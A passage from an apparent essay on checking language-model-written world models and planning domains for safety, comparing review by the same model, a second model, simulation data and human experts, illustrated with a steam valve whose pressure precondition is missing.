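| The same language model | Slips, and plans that conflict with the description | Its own assumptions | More computation |
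| A different language model | Some errors that come from what the first model learned | Assumptions that both models make | A second model, and tests of how often both miss the same errors |
| Simulation or measured data | Wrong predictions in the situations covered | Situations nobody simulated or recorded | Building a simulator, or running sensors and experiments |
| Human experts | Missing conditions and wrong assumptions about the site | Details in long formal texts, and errors that experts share | Expert time, again after each change |

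The results from *PDDLCoder* suggest that a language model reviewing its own work should be shown a plan instead of the rules it wrote. Back-translation into English similarly changes what the checker sees.

A different language model helps less if it has to use the first one's vocabulary. When Amrollahi and colleagues translated laws into logic and back, every prompt contained the same list of defined concepts, which they sketched by hand, expanded with a language model and edited. If such a list for the steam plant didn't include pressure, a second model would have no term for the missing condition. The second model should therefore make its own list of concepts from the plant's documents.

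Measured data can contradict an assumption that every language model makes, but only if the data include a case where the assumption fails. Suppose the pressure was low in 999 of 1,000 recorded valve openings and high in the one that caused an accident. A world model that always predicts a safe result would be right 99.9% of the time but miss the accident. Yu (2026) similarly warns in *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate predictions alone don't establish safety. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for learning world models whose errors developers can measure, but the measurements would still have to cover dangerous situations. A simulator can create those situations safely, as long as its author didn't make the same assumption as the world model's author.

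Human experts can draw on knowledge that isn't in the documents or the data. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) runs VAL and a planner first but calls expert review essential, partly because a domain can have more than one correct description. The LLM-Modulo design also relies on an expert to correct the domain file.

If each clause takes five minutes, reviewing 200 clauses takes about 17 hours, and reviewing only the 50 that a safety proof uses takes about four hours. But missing clauses won't appear in a list of those 50, so the reviewer should see each action with all its preconditions and ask what else must be true for the action to be safe. For the valve, the only precondition listed is that it must be closed, and someone who works with steam would probably notice that something is missing.

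Once the pressure condition is in the world model, a sensor can check it before the robot opens the valve. Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitors that do the same for self-driving cars, but these can check only the assumptions that someone has written down.
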